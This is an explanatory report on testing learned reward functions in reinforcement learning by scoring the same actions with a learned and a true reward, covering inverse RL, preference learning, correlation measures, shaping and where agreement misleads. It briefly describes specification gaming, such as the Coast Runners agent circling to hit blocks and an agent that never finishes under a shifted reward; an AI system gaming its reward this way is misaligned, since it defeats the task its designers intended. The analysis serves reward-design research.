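# Comparing a Learned Reward with the True Reward on the Same Actions: What Agreement Shows and Where It Misleads

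## Reward functions, learned rewards and the agreement test

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high total score. The score comes from a reward function, a rule that gives a number to each step. Programmers often write this rule by hand. When they can't, they fit one to data, such as recordings of an expert at work or people's choices between pairs of video clips. The fitted rule is called a learned reward, and its quality then has to be checked.

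One common check of a learned reward uses an environment with a built-in reward, usually a simulator or a game. Researchers treat the built-in reward as the true reward, then score the same actions with both rewards to see how well the scores match. Researchers use various names for this comparison, and this report uses "agreement test" for all of them.

### States, policies, return and regret

The standard mathematical setting is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states (the situations the agent can be in), a set of actions, a distribution over starting states, a probability for each next state given the present state and action, a reward function, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. In each step, the agent takes action a in state s and moves to state s', and the reward function assigns the step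 a number, R(s, a, s'). A sequence of steps is a trajectory, or an episode if it ends.

*An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (Santana, 2025) gives an example small enough to work through by hand, in which a rabbit moves on a 2×2 grid. The rabbit starts in square A. Square B is east of A, C is north of A, and D is diagonally opposite A. D holds a carrot worth +10, and C is a hazard worth −100. We assume that entering A or B earns nothing.

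A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions: in each state it assigns every action a probability, π(a | s). The return is the sum of rewards over an episode, with later rewards counting for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Discounting reflects the greater uncertainty of distant rewards and keeps endless sums finite. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 10. In Santana's illustration, the rabbit moves east to B, north to the carrot, and then west into the hazard. At γ = 0.9, those three steps return 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0.81 × 100 = −72. If the episode ends at the carrot, the rabbit gets 9. The other two-step route to the carrot, north and then east, runs through the hazard and returns −100 + 9 = −91.

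Regret is the true return of the best policy for the true reward, minus the true return of the policy obtained by optimising the learned reward. Suppose a learned reward gives 1 for reaching the carrot and 0 for everything else, including the hazard. Both routes are then equally good under the learned reward, so an agent trained on it might take the safe route, with a regret of zero, or the hazardous route, with a regret of 9 − (−91) = 100.

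### Why researchers learn rewards, and from what

Two numbers describe everything that matters to the rabbit, but few real tasks are that simple. Even for a standard simulated walking robot, the designers had to combine rewards for staying upright and moving forward with a penalty for effort, according to *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Wan and colleagues, 2025). *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples of cleaning a table and scrambling an egg, where the reward would have to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, but nobody knows exactly which function.

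A plausible hand-written rule can also go badly wrong. The usual example is Coast Runners, a boat-racing game discussed in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). The aim was to finish the race quickly. In DeepMind's account (2020), the agent also earned reward for hitting green blocks along the track, so the best policy became going in circles and hitting the same blocks repeatedly.

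Reward functions are still usually designed by hand. According to *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026), most practitioners train an agent, look at what it does, adjust the reward and start over. Participants in its study went through 40 iterations of their designs even with a metric to guide them. Having a language model write the reward is not a reliable alternative. In *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026) asked one to write rewards for pandemic lockdown rules, insulin dosing and highway driving. Giving the model an extremely detailed description of the desired reward often produced a function no better aligned with that reward than giving it no description.

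Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the learning of a reward from demonstrations. It assumes that the observed agent is pursuing a reward and looks for one that would explain the agent's behaviour, reversing ordinary reinforcement learning, which starts from a reward and looks for good behaviour. Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, list applications that include predicting the routes of taxis and teaching a model helicopter advanced manoeuvres from an expert pilot's flights. IRL is attractive because a learned reward should remain useful after changes in the surroundings that would make a policy copied directly from the expert's actions useless.

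Different rewards can explain the same behaviour. Suppose a single demonstration shows the rabbit going east and then north to the carrot. The true reward explains this route. So does the learned reward above, which has no penalty for the hazard and makes this route one of two equally good ones. A reward of zero everywhere also explains it, because it makes all behaviour equally good. Ng and Russell treated this degeneracy as a key issue in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), and the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) still calls the problem inherently ill-posed. Algorithms address it by adding assumptions. Maximum-entropy IRL, a popular choice, assumes that the expert produces each trajectory with a probability proportional to the exponential of its total reward, so better trajectories are more likely but worse ones still occur. This specifies how behaviour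 follows from a reward, but several rewards can still fit the same behaviour equally well.

Preference comparisons need no demonstrator. Christiano and colleagues showed people two clips of an agent's behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and asked which was better. They then fitted a reward R̂ so that

P(clip 1 preferred) = exp(ΣR̂ over clip 1) / [exp(ΣR̂ over clip 1) + exp(ΣR̂ over clip 2)].

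The formula uses only the difference between the two clips' total rewards. People should prefer a clip whose total is higher by 1 about 73% of the time, and equal totals mean even odds. Adding a constant to the reward at every step changes nothing when the clips are equally long, so the zero point of a reward learned this way is arbitrary, and Christiano and colleagues rescaled theirs before using it. The agent trained on the current reward estimate while new comparisons came in. People took three to five seconds to answer the average query, and about an hour of their time was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip, which they could recognise but could hardly have demonstrated.

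Several of the experiments on agreement use adversarial IRL, which trains a reward and a policy together. *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models* (2016) showed that certain IRL methods are mathematically equivalent to generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces samples and a second, the discriminator, learns to tell them from real data. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) turned this into a practical algorithm in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. In each round, the current policy acts in the environment, and the discriminator D learns to classify steps as the expert's or the policy's, using the form D = exp(f) / (exp(f) + π(a | s)), where f is a trainable function. The policy then trains on the reward log D − log(1 − D), which simplifies to f − log π(a | s). With ideal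 training, f ends up equal to the logarithm of the expert's action probabilities. That is enough for imitation, but it is not yet the true reward, so Fu and colleagues split f into a reward term and a shaping term, which can be added to a reward without changing the best policy.

This loop trains the reward on contrasts between the expert and a succession of half-trained policies. The loop is also slow and can be unstable. In *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) proposed a method that avoids it. On a simulated kitchen task, their method took 1.87 hours, compared with 9.55 for adversarial IRL.

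### Scoring the same actions twice

In the simplest form of the agreement test, the researcher takes a set of actions, each with the state in which the agent took it, scores every action with both the true reward and the learned reward, and compares the scores. In the rabbit example, where the episode ends at the carrot, there are six possible moves within the grid in total.

| Step | True reward | Learned reward |
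|---|---|---|
| A to B | 0 | 0 |
| A to C (hazard) | −100 | 0 |
| B to A | 0 | 0 |
| B to D (carrot) | 10 | 1 |
| C to A | 0 | 0 |
| C to D (carrot) | 10 | 1 |

Apart from the units, the columns match on five of the six steps. A researcher who sampled only the demonstrated route, A to B to D, would have found nothing wrong.

Published versions of the test differ mostly in scale. In 2017, *Online Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Bellman Gradient Iteration* generated 150,000 state-action pairs in each of its grid environments and tracked the correlation between learned and true rewards, which improved as observations came in. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) plotted the two rewards against each other, summed over stretches of 25 and of 1,000 steps, because a fully aligned model would put every point on a straight line. *Learning the Value Systems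 of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has the same kind of plot, with one point per state-action pair.

In the fullest recent comparison, Chen and colleagues scored rewards from nine methods against the true reward on six simulated tasks, using the same state-action samples for both functions each time. On a scale where 1 means the two scores lie exactly on a rising line, their own method averaged 0.77, adversarial IRL 0.66 and the weakest method 0.47. Adversarial IRL ranged from 0.44 in the kitchen to 0.77 on the largest maze.

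The agreement test requires a true reward, and experimenters usually have one because they built it into the experiment. Fu and colleagues trained their expert on the true reward, recorded its behaviour, and hid the reward from the learning algorithm. Christiano and colleagues ran some experiments with an artificial judge that always preferred the clip with the higher true reward. Comparison with a true reward is rarely possible outside benchmarks, as Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) concede in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, yet those are the cases for which people want learned rewards. Researchers can still compare learned rewards with each other. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (2026) did so for people's choices in a pedestrian task and a highway task, and found that two variants of adversarial IRL agreed with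 each other about as well as repeated runs of a single variant did. This is some evidence that the learned rewards are stable, but weaker evidence that they are correct, because related methods can share a mistake.

When the data come from people, the "true" reward may also differ from what those people want. In the Atari experiments, the rewards learned from human preferences failed to match the game's own score in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. One reason was that the person teaching wanted something else. In Montezuma's Revenge, the person tried to punish deaths, which the game's reward does not do, so part of the mismatch there came from treating the game's score as the true reward.

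Researchers run the test anyway, mainly because it takes little computation. Once both reward functions exist, scoring a step means evaluating each function once, with no further training. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues compared how the true and learned rewards ranked 500 trajectories that they had saved while training a policy on the true reward. Collecting those trajectories required training, but the same 500 can be used to test any number of learned rewards.

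The main alternative is the retraining test, in which researchers train a new policy from scratch on the learned reward and then measure that policy's true return. *Learning Causally Invariant Reward Functions from Diverse Demonstrations* (2024), for instance, trained each new policy for a million steps before scoring it.

Retraining takes more compute than direct comparison but doesn't replace it. *LEMUR* (2026) explains that a policy's return cannot show whether a reward model has recovered the intended objective or merely correlates with it on the states the policy visited. Chen and colleagues used both tests on their maze and kitchen tasks.

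Arora and Doshi more bluntly call the direct comparison not useful. Multiplying a reward by a positive constant or adding a constant to it can leave the best policy unchanged while making the raw numbers quite different. Conversely, two rewards that agree almost everywhere may lead to very different behaviour because of a few state-action pairs, as the rabbit's hazard shows. Arora and Doshi prefer to compare the values of the resulting policies under the true reward. Their objection applies most strongly to raw differences between scores, and the correlations in common use avoid part of it. One therefore has to ask what a given version of the test measures, when it passes a reward that would produce bad behaviour, and when it fails a harmless one. The hardest question is whether a good result shows that the learned reward contains the information that defines the task, or only something that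 happened to correlate with the true reward on the sampled actions.

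## How the two rewards are scored and compared

Two researchers can run the agreement test on the same pair of rewards and get quite different results, depending on whose actions they score, whether they score single steps or whole episodes, and how they reduce the two sets of scores to one number.

### From actions to two columns of scores

The test starts with an agent acting in the environment. The agent may be the expert, one that picks actions at random, the one that trained alongside the learned reward, or a mixture of these. In *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019) wanted trajectories of varying quality from their simulated walking robots. They trained an agent on the true reward, saved a copy of its policy after every five updates, and recorded a 1,000-step trajectory from each copy.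 A correlation is informative only if the scores vary, and a finished expert's scores would have varied much less.

The researcher then chooses whether to compare the rewards on single steps, segments of fixed length, or whole episodes. For segments and episodes, they add up the rewards of the steps.

It isn't always obvious which function to score as the learned reward. In adversarial IRL, for example, one can score the whole trained function f or only its reward term. *IQ-Learn* (Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2021) learns Q(s, a), an estimate of how good it is to take action a in state s and carry on from there, instead of a separate reward function. The reward for a step is then recovered as Q(s, a) − γV(s'), where V(s') is the estimated value of the next state.

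The learned reward also changes during training, so the researcher has to choose when to compare it with the true reward. For the scatter plots in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, the experimenters froze the policy and the reward after a successful run. When an artificial judge had supplied the preferences, they chose the most successful of several runs, so those plots show the method at its best. They had only one run per game with human preferences.

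Researchers then often normalise the scores, since a learned reward has no natural units. Brown and colleagues rescaled the predicted returns to the range of the true returns before plotting them. This is harmless because multiplying every return by the same positive number, or adding the same constant to each, preserves their order and relative spacing. Other transformations are riskier. Before training policies on their Atari rewards, Brown and colleagues passed each step's reward through a sigmoid, an S-shaped function with outputs between 0 and 1. A sigmoid preserves the order of single steps but can change the order of episodes, so the result of a comparison can depend on whether it uses the reward from before or after the sigmoid.

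The last step is to plot the two columns against each other or compute a coefficient. A plot shows bends, clusters and stray points. A coefficient loses most of that detail but can be used to rank methods.

### What the coefficients measure

Pearson's correlation measures how close the points in a scatter plot lie to a straight line. For true scores x and learned scores y, with averages x̄ and ȳ, it is

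r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² · Σ(y − ȳ)²].

The correlation r lies between −1 and 1. Suppose five actions have true scores of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10, and learned scores of 2, 3, 4, 5 and 5.5. The averages are 4 and 3.9, the numerator is 17, and the two sums of squares are 50 and 8.2, so r = 17/√410, or about 0.84. The learned reward ranks the actions correctly, but it shrinks the gap between the best score and the next best from 6 to 0.5.

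Spearman's correlation applies the same formula to ranks instead of scores. Here it is exactly 1, because the ranks are identical. The shrunken gap can still matter if the scores belong to single steps and are added up over an episode, because the learned reward can then rank episodes wrongly even with a perfect rank correlation on steps. For example, an episode containing the steps worth 10 and 1 has a true total of 11, while an episode with two steps worth 4 each has a true total of 8. The learned totals are 7.5 and 10, so the learned reward ranks the second episode higher.

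Pearson's correlation has the opposite weakness, because one extreme score can dominate it. If the true scores stay the same and the learned scores are 4, 3, 2, 1 and 10, the lower four are in exactly reversed order. Spearman's correlation is then 0, but Pearson's is still 0.80 because the last pair of scores contributes 36 of the 40 units in its numerator.

One can also go through the scores pair by pair. Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs that both rewards put in the same order, with 50% expected from guessing. It is the usual measure for language-model rewards. Brown and colleagues used it to check human judges, whose rankings of recorded Atari games matched the true scores on 63% to 88% of pairs, depending on the game. Kendall's correlation carries the same information on a scale from −1 to 1: without ties, it is twice the pairwise accuracy minus 1. With ties, a common version called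 tau-b is

τ = (P − Q) / √[(P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀)],

where P counts the pairs in the same order, Q the pairs in opposite order, X₀ the pairs tied only under the learned reward, and Y₀ the pairs tied only under the true reward.

Ties are common when most steps have zero reward, as in the rabbit example, where the learned reward has no penalty for the hazard. The table shows all four measures for the rabbit's six moves and for the two sets of five scores.

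| Scores compared | Pearson | Spearman | Kendall (tau-b) | Pairwise accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True 1, 2, 3, 4, 10; learned 2, 3, 4, 5, 5.5 | 0.84 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 100% |
| True 1, 2, 3, 4, 10; learned 4, 3, 2, 1, 10 | 0.80 | 0.00 | −0.20 | 40% |
| The rabbit's six moves | 0.42 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 73% |

For the rabbit, Pearson's correlation shows the problem most clearly. The rank measures stay high because the hazard ranks only one place below the neutral moves, whether its penalty is 100 or 1. The 73% accuracy counts ties under the learned reward as errors. A researcher who dropped those ties would report 100%, which would hide the learned reward's only omission, the hazard.

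Gleave and colleagues turned the practice of plotting returns against each other into a distance between rewards, named Episode Return Correlation. The researcher samples episodes, computes each one's return under both rewards, takes Pearson's correlation ρ of the returns, and reports

D = √((1 − ρ)/2).

Low values of D are good, despite the name. D is 0 for perfect correlation, about 0.71 for none and 1 for a perfect inverse relation. When both sets of returns are rescaled to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, D is half the root-mean-square difference between them. It therefore obeys the triangle inequality, which means that the distance between two rewards is never greater than the sum of their distances to a third. The square root also spreads out high correlations, so that 0.99 and 0.90 become distances of 0.07 and 0.22. In the experiments of Gleave and colleagues, D predicted how similar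 the trained policies would be, but it was highly sensitive to the sampled episodes, and shaping can change it when episodes start in different states.

### Order, spacing and the moment of measurement

Reporting two coefficients side by side takes almost no extra work and can be revealing. Yu, Song and Ermon (2019) did so in *Multi-Agent Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, for a version of adversarial IRL that handles several agents. They used three small simulated worlds. In two of them, agents cooperated to reach landmarks. In the third, keep-away, one agent tried to reach a target while an adversary that didn't know the target tried to get in the way. The experts trained on the true rewards, and the algorithm learned from 200 episodes of their behaviour, each 50 steps long.

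The rival method was a multi-agent form of generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL). It trains a discriminator D, as adversarial IRL does, but its discriminator contains no separate reward function, so Yu and colleagues scored actions with log D.

In keep-away, adversarial IRL did better than its rival on both measures. Averaged over the two players, its Spearman correlation was 0.72 against the rival's 0.54, and its Pearson correlation was 0.69 against 0.45. The adversary's learned reward had a Spearman correlation of 0.91 and a Pearson correlation of 0.67, so it had the order nearly right but the spacing less so. For the agent seeking the target, the Spearman correlation was 0.53 and the Pearson correlation was 0.72. A few extreme scores can make the Pearson correlation higher than the Spearman, as in the second row of the table above, but we can't tell from the coefficients alone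 whether that happened here.

The choice of coefficient also affects how poorly the rival appears to perform. In the two cooperative worlds, its Spearman correlations were 0.79 and 0.88, which many readers would consider a success, but its Pearson correlations were 0.56 and 0.61. Yu and colleagues describe the comparison once as over state-action pairs and once as over trajectory returns, so the unit is unclear.

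When the correlation was measured mattered even more. In one of the cooperative worlds, where three agents had to reach three landmarks, the rival's Pearson correlation started high and fell sharply as training went on, while that of adversarial IRL stayed high throughout. The rival's scores come from a discriminator, which can easily recognise the expert's actions early in training, when the learner acts badly. At that stage, it gives high scores to much the same behaviour as the true reward does. As the learner comes to resemble the expert, the discriminator can do no better than output 0.5 for every action, and its scores then contain no information about the task.

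The rival's policy was still fairly good by the end, with an average return of −52.8, compared with −43.2 for the experts, −47.5 for adversarial IRL and −391 for random actions. So the fall in correlation resulted partly from successful imitation. A researcher who measured only early in training would have reported a high correlation for a signal that later became useless as a reward.

### Steps, segments and whole episodes

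The highest correlations in this literature tend to come from comparing total reward over whole episodes. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, Garg and colleagues learned a reward from ten demonstrations and found a Pearson correlation of 0.99 between its episode totals and the true ones. The same comparison gave 0.90 for GAIL and 0.72 for SQIL, a method that assigns a reward of 1 to the expert's steps and 0 to the learner's. Garg and colleagues also report correlations of 0.99 for CartPole (balancing a pole on a cart), 0.92 for LunarLander, 0.86 for the running robot Half-Cheetah and 0.67 for the video game Pong.

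These figures are impressive, but summing rewards over an episode can raise a correlation in two ways that have little to do with the reward's quality at each step.

One is that errors average out. Suppose the learned reward equals the true reward plus a random error, drawn afresh at each step with a variance of 9. Suppose also that the true reward is constant within an episode and varies between episodes with a variance of 1, because some policies are better than others. The correlation over segments of n steps is then

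1 / √(1 + 9/n).

The correlation is then 0.32 for single steps, 0.86 for 25 steps and 0.996 for 1,000 steps, so a reward that gives almost no information about a single action can look nearly perfect on episodes. Longer segments do not average out an error that recurs at every step, such as a small bonus for spinning in place, because it accumulates as fast as the true reward does. They also bring no improvement if no episode is consistently better than another, so that the true reward also fluctuates independently from step to step.

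The plots in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* show the effect of a longer window. In Q\*bert, the player hops around a pyramid and scores by covering tiles. Over 25 steps, the length of the clips people had compared, the reward learned from human preferences missed fine distinctions, such as whether the agent had covered one tile or two, while a reward learned from the artificial judge captured them. Over 1,000 steps, both rewards lined up well with the game's score. Hero showed a similar pattern, and in Enduro, a driving game, both rewards agreed with the score, especially over long stretches. The experimenters concluded that the short-range misses do not matter much over long timescales. This seems right for judging whole games, though a coarse reward presumably still gives an agent less help in choosing its next hop.

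Episode length can also raise the correlation between returns. Suppose a learned reward gives 1 for every step, whatever the agent does, so its return is the number of steps. If four episodes last 100, 300, 600 and 1,000 steps and have true returns of 200, 900, 1,500 and 3,000, the Pearson correlation between the two sets of returns is 0.99, although the learned reward contains no information about the task. On single steps the correlation would be undefined, because the learned reward never varies.

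Differences in episode length can inflate the correlation in Hopper, where an episode ends early if the robot falls. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026) cut Hopper recordings into clips of up to 200 steps and observed that the longer clips typically showed more successful behaviour. In CartPole, the true return equals the episode length because the true reward is 1 for every step until the pole falls, so almost any learned reward with a steady positive average will correlate with it. Half-Cheetah episodes all have the same length, so the correlation of 0.86 there is better evidence of agreement than the 0.99 for CartPole.

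The Hopper reward may still reflect more than the number of steps, since GAIL and SQIL scored lower in the same environment. But reporting the correlation that a constant reward achieves on the same episodes, or comparing average rewards per step, would be easy and would make the 0.99 much easier to interpret. Garg and colleagues name a separate limitation, which is that their recovered rewards depend on how the environment responds to actions and so are harder to reuse where those responses differ.

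Episode length seems to have distorted the reward learned in one experiment by Brown and colleagues. Their method, T-REX, learns a reward from demonstrations ranked from worst to best, all of which can be poor. In Pong, the demonstrator lost every game by at least six points, and the learned reward ended up favouring longer games without a clear win or loss. Narrow defeats take longer than crushing ones, so length was presumably a good guide to quality among the demonstrations but a bad one once winning was possible.

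Brown and colleagues used scatter plots of returns to look for this kind of failure. For each of eight Atari games, they trained the reward on 12 demonstrations and then plotted learned returns against true returns, including for episodes much better than any demonstration. They judged the plots by eye and reported no correlation coefficients. In five games (Beam Rider, Breakout, Enduro, Seaquest and Space Invaders), the two returns kept rising together beyond the demonstrator's range. The match was weaker in Pong, Q\*bert and Hero.

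The plots were a fair but unreliable guide to how well an agent performed after training on the learned rewards. In Breakout, the agent averaged 221 points, compared with 32 for the best demonstration. In Hero, it scored zero, although the best demonstration had scored 13,235. In Q\*bert, however, the agent averaged over 32,000 points against a best demonstration of 800, despite the poor plot. It had found a repeatable trick of luring an enemy off the edge of the pyramid, which did not appear in the demonstrations.

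### Ranking whole trajectories

More recent work has moved towards Kendall's correlation. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) proposed the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, which is Kendall's tau-b between a person's ranking of trajectories and the ranking by return under a given reward and discount factor. If the person's ranking is replaced with one from the true reward, the coefficient measures how well the two rewards agree on whole trajectories.

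The coefficient can also cover uncertain outcomes, which makes up for some of what rank measures miss. In an example from Muslimani and colleagues, a reward gives a return of 10 for driving safely, 0 for staying parked and −50 for crashing, which is a sensible order. A fourth option is a policy that drives safely nine times out of ten and otherwise crashes. Its expected return is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so it ranks above staying parked, although a person would probably prefer to stay parked. The reward's ranking matches the person's on five of the six possible pairs, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. Without this policy, it would be 1. Including the policy tests whether the penalty for crashing is large enough, which can't be judged from the order of the three certain outcomes.

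The comparison may not need many trajectories. In a small grid game where the agent has to find food and water, Muslimani and colleagues found that coefficients computed from 12 trajectories correlated highly with those from 1,200. They had chosen the trajectories for variety, taking them from agents partly trained on different rewards, and they warn that trajectories from only one part of the environment can miss misalignment elsewhere. We don't know whether 12 would be enough for larger tasks.

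In the same game, 11 practitioners chose between pairs of reward functions. They picked the one that trained better policies 65% of the time when they saw only the reward functions, and 93% of the time when they also saw the coefficient. The study was small, and the "expert" ranking behind the coefficient came from the game's performance measure, so the study shows what the coefficient can do when the reference ranking is correct.

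*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* extended this to practitioners tuning rewards by hand. With the coefficient, they produced more successful policies and reported a 30% lower mental workload. The paper also used the coefficient as an objective for training reward models. A reward trained this way needs testing on fresh trajectories, because training directly optimized its score on the old ones.

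Kharyal and colleagues used the coefficient to check R4, a method that learns rewards from ratings such as "bad", "neutral" and "good". In these experiments, a program assigned the ratings according to the true reward. They compared R4 with four other methods on three simulated robots, ranking trajectories from training. The table shows the results for R4 and PEBBLE, which learns from preferences between pairs of clips, and the true returns of the policies trained on each reward.

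| Task | Coefficient: R4 | Coefficient: PEBBLE | True return: R4 | True return: PEBBLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, walking | 0.72 | 0.47 | 737 | 246 |
| Cheetah, running | 0.60 | 0.88 | 748 | 464 |
| Humanoid, standing | 0.63 | 0.35 | 537 | 30 |

R4 had the highest coefficient of the five methods for the walker and the humanoid. Its lead for the walker was modest, since QPA, another preference-based method, reached 0.65. For the cheetah, three of the other four methods had higher coefficients than R4, yet R4 produced the best policy. Excluding ties, R4's reward ordered about 80% of cheetah trajectory pairs correctly, compared with 94% for PEBBLE's.

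One possible reason is that the coefficient gives every pair equal weight. Trajectories from the whole of training include many clumsy early attempts, and a reward can get a high coefficient by ranking those correctly even if it is less accurate on the fast runs that a good policy has to choose between. The trajectories may also have differed between methods, in which case 0.60 and 0.88 were measured on different data and are not directly comparable.

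## Differences that change behaviour and differences that do not

Results like R4's in the cheetah task can have another cause. Some changes to a learned reward alter its correlation with the true reward without changing behaviour at all, and others ruin behaviour without altering the correlation.

### Changes that keep policies in the same order

The simplest harmless change is to multiply every reward by the same positive number. All returns scale by the same factor, so the ranking of policies stays the same. Adding a constant k to the reward at every step also preserves the ranking if the task never ends, where it adds k/(1 − γ) to every return, or if all episodes have the same length. It can change the ranking when the agent has some influence over how long an episode lasts.

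Potential shaping is less obvious. One picks any function Φ of the state, the potential, and adds γΦ(s') − Φ(s) to the reward for each step. When the discount is 1, this means that the agent receives Φ on entering a state and pays it back on leaving. Over an episode of n steps from s₀ to sₙ, everything cancels except at the two ends, and the return changes by

γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀).

The first term is zero if Φ is zero where episodes end, and in an endless discounted task it shrinks to zero. The second depends only on the starting state, which the agent doesn't choose. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that shaping preserves the best policies. They also proved that, without further assumptions about the environment, any other kind of added reward may change which policy is best.

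Ng and colleagues traced some well-known "bugs" in hand-designed bonuses to a failure to use this form. For example, if an agent gets a bonus of 1 for every step towards a goal and no penalty for stepping away, it can collect reward indefinitely by walking back and forth. If the bonus is instead the change in a potential, and there is no discounting, the bonuses over any round trip sum to zero.

Shaping can still affect how quickly an agent learns. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that an agent receiving shaping rewards makes the same updates as an unshaped agent whose initial estimates of the actions' values come from the potential. A good potential can therefore speed up learning in the same way as good initial estimates.

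Redistribution over next states applies to actions with uncertain outcomes. It moves reward from one outcome to another while keeping the action's average reward the same:

E[R₂(s, a, S')] = E[R₁(s, a, S')],

where the average runs over the next states S' that can follow action a in state s. Expected returns depend only on these averages, so no policy gains or loses.

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that the list is complete for environments with finitely many states and actions in which the agent can reach every state. In these environments, two rewards give all policies the same order of expected return exactly when they differ by some combination of positive scaling, potential shaping and redistribution. Potential shaping already includes the constant shift, because adding a constant k in an endless discounted task is the same as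 shaping with Φ = k/(γ − 1) in every state.

The theorem is about the order of all policies, including bad ones. If only the best policy matters, many more changes to the reward are harmless. Suppose three routes return 3, 2 and 1 under the true reward, and 3, 1 and 2 under the learned reward. A perfectly trained agent takes the first route under either reward. But requiring the full order to match is safer, because if that route is blocked or training falls short of the best policy, the agent may take the worse of the other two.

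The table shows how each change affects behaviour and three versions of the agreement test. The last row covers changes, such as applying a sigmoid, that preserve the order of individual rewards but alter the spacing between them.

| Change to the reward | Order of policies | Pearson, single steps | Spearman, single steps | Pearson, episode returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive scaling | Same | Same | Same | Same |
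| Constant shift | Same if episodes are endless or equally long | Same | Same | Same if episodes are equally long |
| Potential shaping (Φ = 0 at the end) | Same | Can change | Can change | Same if all episodes share a starting state |
| Redistribution | Same | Can change | Can change | Can change |
| Altered spacing | Can change | Can change | Same | Can change |

No other column matches the second column exactly. The column for episode returns comes closest, and *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains why. For trajectories from a given starting state, shaping and positive scaling are equivalent to multiplying the return by a positive number and adding a constant, the operations that leave Pearson's correlation unchanged. A perfect correlation over every possible trajectory from one starting state would therefore prove that the two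 rewards agree about behaviour from that state. Real tests use only a sample of trajectories and seldom find a perfect correlation.

### Low agreement, same behaviour

Comparing rewards on single steps can mislead badly. In one example, an agent starts in S, passes through either L or R, and ends in T, without discounting. The learned reward is the true reward shaped with a potential of 3 at L and 0 elsewhere.

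| Step | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| S to L | 0 | 3 |
| S to R | 1 | 1 |
| L to T | 3 | 0 |
| R to T | 0 | 0 |

The learned and true rewards give the same return on each route, 3 through L and 1 through R. The only difference is that the learned reward arrives one step earlier on the route through L. Yet the correlations across the four steps are all negative (Pearson's is −0.5, Spearman's is −0.39 and Kendall's is −0.40), and a researcher who looked only at them would reject the learned reward.

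Comparing returns solves the problem here because both routes start at S. Now suppose that episodes can start in X or Y, and that the agent can choose from either state a route with a true return of 1 or one with a true return of 3. Shaping with Φ(Y) = 10 lowers both learned returns from Y by 10. The true returns of the four routes are 1, 3, 1 and 3, and the learned returns are 1, 3, −9 and −7. Their correlation is 0.20, which makes the Episode Return Correlation distance 0.63, even though the best route from each start is the same under both rewards.

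Gleave and colleagues ran into this problem in PointMass, a toy task in which an agent accelerates left or right along a line to reach the origin. One reward gave 1 whenever the agent was within 0.05 of the origin. Another added a shaping term based on the change in the agent's distance from the origin. The two rewards are equivalent, so the distance between them should have been 0, but Episode Return Correlation gave 0.56, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.37. Computing a separate correlation for each starting state would avoid the error in a task with only a few starting states, but PointMass has a continuous range of them.

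Redistribution can make a comparison of returns misleading even with a single starting state. Suppose a safe action is worth 4 under both rewards, and a risky action leads to outcome W or Z with equal probability. The true reward is 5 for either outcome, while the learned reward is 10 for W and 0 for Z. Over two episodes with the safe action and two with the risky one, one ending in W and one in Z, the true returns are 4, 4, 5 and 5, and the learned returns are 4, 4, 10 and 0. Their correlation is only 0.14, but the risky action is worth 5 on average under both rewards, so it is the better choice under both.

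This difference is harmless only at those odds. If the probability of W falls to one in four, the risky action is worth 2.5 under the learned reward, and an agent trained on it will wrongly choose the safe action. Redistribution is therefore less robust than potential shaping, which preserves the best policies at any odds, as long as the discount stays the same.

Researchers have also found low correlations alongside good training results in practice. In *Eureka*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023) had a language model write reward functions for simulated robots. Most of these rewards correlated only weakly with those human experts had written for the same tasks, yet they trained better policies. A few correlated negatively with the human rewards and still did better. The experiment measured success at each task separately, so the human rewards were not the true reward. Some of the disagreement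 may therefore have been harmless shaping, and some may have come from the language model's rewards describing the task better, but the correlations alone can't separate the two.

### High agreement, different behaviour

Errors in the other direction are more dangerous, because a researcher who sees a high correlation has little reason to look further.

Suppose, for example, that an agent has to cross a field. The true reward is −1 for each step on ordinary ground and −3 for each step in mud, and the episode ends when the agent reaches the far side. The learned reward is higher by 2 at every step, so it is 1 on ordinary ground and −1 in mud. The Pearson correlation between the two rewards across steps is exactly 1. With γ = 0.9, crossing in four ordinary steps has a true return of −3.44, while wandering on ordinary ground forever has a true return of −10. Under the learned reward, these returns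 become 3.44 and 10, so an agent trained on it will never finish.

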